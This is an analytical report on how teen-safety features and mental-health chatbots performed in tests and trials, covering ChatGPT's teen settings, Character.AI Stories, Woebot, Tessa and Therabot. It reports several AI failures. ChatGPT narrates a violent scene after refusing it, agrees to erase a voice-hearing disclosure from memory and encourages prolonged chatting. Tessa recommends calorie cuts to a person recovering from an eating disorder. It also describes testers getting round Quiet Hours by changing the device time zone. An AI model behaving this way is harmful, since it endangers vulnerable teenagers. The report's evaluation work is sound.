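After the launch, about 52 of the 201 replies gave no crisis resource, though nearly all the replies suggested telling an adult, which the institute counted separately. The share of replies naming a hotline fell much more for prompts about depression (from 63% to 3%) than for prompts about suicide and self-harm (from 88% to 77%), where 88% still gave some resource. Because a single miss can be fatal, the institute requires 95% for clear disclosures.

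ChatGPT was much better at refusing unsafe requests. It turned down every request for romantic or sexual roleplay and generally gave no instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting. The clinicians judged much of what it wrote about mental health sound. In one conversation about an eating disorder, it flagged a fluttering heartbeat and near-fainting as signs of danger, refused to name a minimum number of calories and told the teenager to see a doctor.

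ChatGPT's refusals could also fail partway through a reply. Asked to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, ChatGPT said it wouldn't, and then began narrating the scene. The filter on romance caught "I want to kiss you" but missed "Are you cheating on me?", which ChatGPT answered in the role of a partner. When a tester described hearing voices and then claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosure from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. Wysa's app had a similar flaw because it let users dismiss a crisis prompt.

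### Alerts, clocks and ages

The parental alerts were the weakest safeguard in these tests. On more than a dozen new accounts, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly for up to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. Over weeks of other testing, two accounts with a long record of such conversations produced a total of four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The two after the launch arrived within an hour.

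OpenAI objected that alerts work only after parent and teen accounts have been linked for about three hours, and that much of the testing took place before then. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. It thinks the alerts depend on an account's history. The results fit that explanation, but four alerts are too few to establish how the system works. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account during a crisis would want to know about the delay.

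Some features could have given firmer protection than a language model's judgement because they controlled access to the app. Quiet Hours, for example, closes ChatGPT at times the parent chooses, and nothing a teenager types can reopen it. But testers got round it by changing the time zone on the device, because the feature relied on a clock that the teenager controlled. OpenAI could fix that by using the parent's time zone. Study Hours, which starts new chats in a tutoring mode, was even easier to leave, since a teenager only had to delete "@study" from a message. OpenAI told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that it had deliberately made Study Hours flexible after consulting education experts and teenagers.

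Age checks affect both companies' strategies. The institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over seven days, talking about middle school and saying they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged their age, but the system never moved them into the teenage version. The test shows that a child can spend a week without the full protections. OpenAI says its age prediction can take two weeks and that it adds some protections in the meantime, so the system might still have identified the testers as minors after the test ended.

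### How far to trust the tests

The institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. The individual findings are more useful than the rating, since a parent might reasonably weigh homework help against missed referrals differently than the institute did.

The institute acknowledges that the teenage settings may not have caused the fall in hotline referrals after the launch, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September. The testers also didn't measure how consistently they scored replies. The prompts came from people acting as teenagers in trouble, so the 26% of replies without a resource can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

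OpenAI says its own, larger dataset shows that ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to users under 18 over the same period. This doesn't contradict the tests, because the number could rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or if it offered hotlines more often when nobody needed one. In the institute's tests, 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD drew a crisis resource that the experts thought unnecessary. To show whether its data conflict with the tests, OpenAI would need to publish the share of serious disclosures that got a suitable reply.

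Nobody has run an equivalent test on Stories, and most of it would be impossible because a tester can't type "I just need to make a plan to end it" when the screen shows only three buttons. A teenager in trouble can't type it either, so she gets no crisis resource unless the story has a help screen. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in about three quarters of the test cases.

The ban's effect on that teenager depends on what she does next. She may be better off if she talks to a friend, but if she registers elsewhere as a 19-year-old, she may end up in open chat with weaker protections than before. Judging the ban's overall effect therefore requires data on where Character.AI's teenagers went, and that data is missing.

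### Do stories protect people by ending?

One argument for Stories doesn't depend on which sentences a filter blocks. The reader of a story knows that somebody invented the events, and the story ends. A chat has no fictional frame or ending unless someone adds them. The character addresses the user directly, may remember what the user said yesterday, and can always answer another message.

The tests of ChatGPT give this argument some support. When a tester said that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." When asked whether they could talk all night, it agreed but mentioned sleep. Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats.

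The new version also rarely asked questions in crisis conversations. Before the launch, almost every reply to a prompt that warranted a referral contained at least one question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did, though many replies still ended by offering to help with something else. The institute concluded that the new version had dropped the safety checks but still encouraged users to keep chatting.

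However, a story's ending is a weaker limit than it looks, because Character.AI's users could replay the story to see other outcomes or start a new one straight away. The company also promoted Stories as a way for teenagers to keep engaging with "their favorite Characters". A story set in a vampire café may not feel like fiction to someone who has spent months confiding in one of its characters. Viewers invented inner lives even for the Oz Project's Woggles, which said far less.

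Developers can also build endings into chats. Quiet Hours does this crudely, as did Character.AI's temporary two-hour limit. A daily limit across all chats would address all-night conversations more directly than a change of format, and a story app that released endless new episodes would need the same limit. Developers cannot easily give a chat the fictional frame of a story, however. A teenager asking ChatGPT about her own father is talking about real life, and an assistant that treated the conversation as a story would not help her.

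The argument is plausible, but no study has compared dependence on stories with dependence on chat. Researchers could easily test it by giving volunteers the same characters in both formats and measuring how long they stay, how well they sleep and how they feel when access stops.

### Trials of scripted and generative chatbots

Mental health researchers have better evidence on whether people benefit, because they randomly assign some participants to a chatbot and compare them with the rest. People could type to Woebot, the best-known scripted chatbot, but human writers had prepared its replies, which taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, generates its replies with a language model trained on therapy dialogues that experts helped to write.

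Trials usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. With an effect size of 0.44, a randomly chosen person from the chatbot group has about a 62% chance of doing better than one from the other group. With 0.85, the chance is about 73%. With no effect, it would be 50%.

| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Effect size |
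|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot, scripted (2017) | 70 young adults | An e-book about depression | 0.44 for depression |
| Tessa, scripted (2022) | 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder | A waiting list | About 0.20 for worries about weight and shape |
| Therabot, generative (2025) | 210 adults with depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder | A waiting list | 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.63 to 0.82 for eating-disorder concerns |

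Therabot's figures are the highest, but the trials don't show that generating text was the reason. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile tested Woebot for two weeks with students who reported symptoms of depression or anxiety. Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot for four weeks with people who had clinically significant symptoms and so had more room to improve. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average, while the students used Woebot about 12 times, mostly for short sessions.

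The comparison groups also differed. An e-book gives people something to do, while people on a waiting list may put off looking for other help, so trials with waiting lists tend to produce larger effects. Comparing Tessa with Therabot is fairer because both trials used waiting lists and measured worries about weight. Therabot's effect was at least three times as large, but the Tessa trial was much bigger, and its participants received a short prevention programme rather than a chatbot they could talk to about anything.

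Reviews that combine many trials don't settle whether generative chatbots work better than those that pick prepared replies. Li and colleagues (2023) found larger effects on psychological distress for generative chatbots, about 1.2 against 0.5, but their review appeared before the Therabot trial and included only a few generative chatbots. Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked only at generative chatbots and found an average effect of 0.30, barely distinguishable from zero. These averages are probably a poor guide to either type, because the chatbots, participants and comparison groups vary so much. That would explain why the first review favors generated text while the second could be used to argue that it works worse than Woebot.

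To isolate the effect of open-ended replies, a trial would have to assign similar people to either a scripted or a generative chatbot and keep the therapy content and amount of use the same. Researchers could also give both groups the same model and restrict it to prepared sentences for one group. This design would more directly answer the publisher's question about what is lost by narrowing than the existing trials do.

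### What the trials recorded about harm

Harm is even harder to compare, because trials rarely measure it in the same way. The students complained mainly that Woebot misunderstood them or repeated itself, which are problems of quality that may not hurt anyone. Small trials also miss rare harms. Even if none of the 34 students who used Woebot had been harmed, the true rate of harm could have been as high as about 8%.

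Heinz and colleagues watched for problems more closely. Staff reviewed Therabot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over participants' safety, for example when somebody expressed suicidal thoughts, which mostly reflects how unwell the participants were. They stepped in another 13 times to correct the model's mistakes, which were inappropriate replies such as medical advice. Those 13 corrections came from 106 people. If the same rate held for 100,000 users, staff would have about 12,000 replies to correct.

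This monitoring also limits what we can conclude from the trial about Therabot on its own, because the benefits came from a generative chatbot whose work people checked. That is a reasonable way to offer treatment, but an expensive one. A company that released the same model without the staff couldn't cite the trial as evidence of safety. The trial does show that an open-ended chatbot can be useful to people with serious symptoms when it is closely supervised, and publishers who accept only fixed scripts in this field should take that result seriously.

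Woebot's app closed on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements for marketing it as a treatment. She also said that regulators hadn't worked out how to deal with language models, which the company wanted to use. The closure, like Character.AI's bankruptcy, is weak evidence about whether the format worked, but it suggests that a company making careful medical claims for a narrow product can face higher costs than one whose general chatbot people happen to use for therapy.

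### How a scripted chatbot began giving diet advice

Tessa, the scripted chatbot in the trial with 700 women, shows that a bounded product can stop being bounded. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft at Washington University in St. Louis designed it to help prevent eating disorders. It guided users through a fixed programme on body image, with replies written in advance. Even with this script, Chan and colleagues (2022) found in a review of its conversations that it sometimes responded to unexpected remarks in ways that could reinforce harmful behaviour.

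The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, offered Tessa to the public. In spring 2023 it announced that it would close its telephone helpline, and many people understood Tessa to be the replacement. In May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried it. Tessa told her that she could safely lose one to two pounds a week, and recommended eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and weighing herself regularly. A doctor might give that advice to some patients, but it could cause a relapse in someone recovering from an eating disorder.

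The charity took Tessa down within days. Cass, the company that ran the software, had added generative features the year before. Its chief executive said their contract allowed the change, while the charity said it hadn't known that Tessa could now produce new text. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had never designed Tessa to give such advice.

The Tessa case shows that a bounded chatbot can lose its guarantee without a clever attacker or a difficult user. The charity believed that Tessa could say only what its authors had written, but that stopped being true after a software update. The trial's results applied only to the version the 700 women had used. A publisher who buys a bounded chatbot from another company therefore needs a contract that forbids such changes without approval, and should check the running software against the approved script after every update. One case can't show how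 often generative chatbots give dangerous advice, and the scripted version also made mistakes, so it wasn't a perfectly safe baseline.
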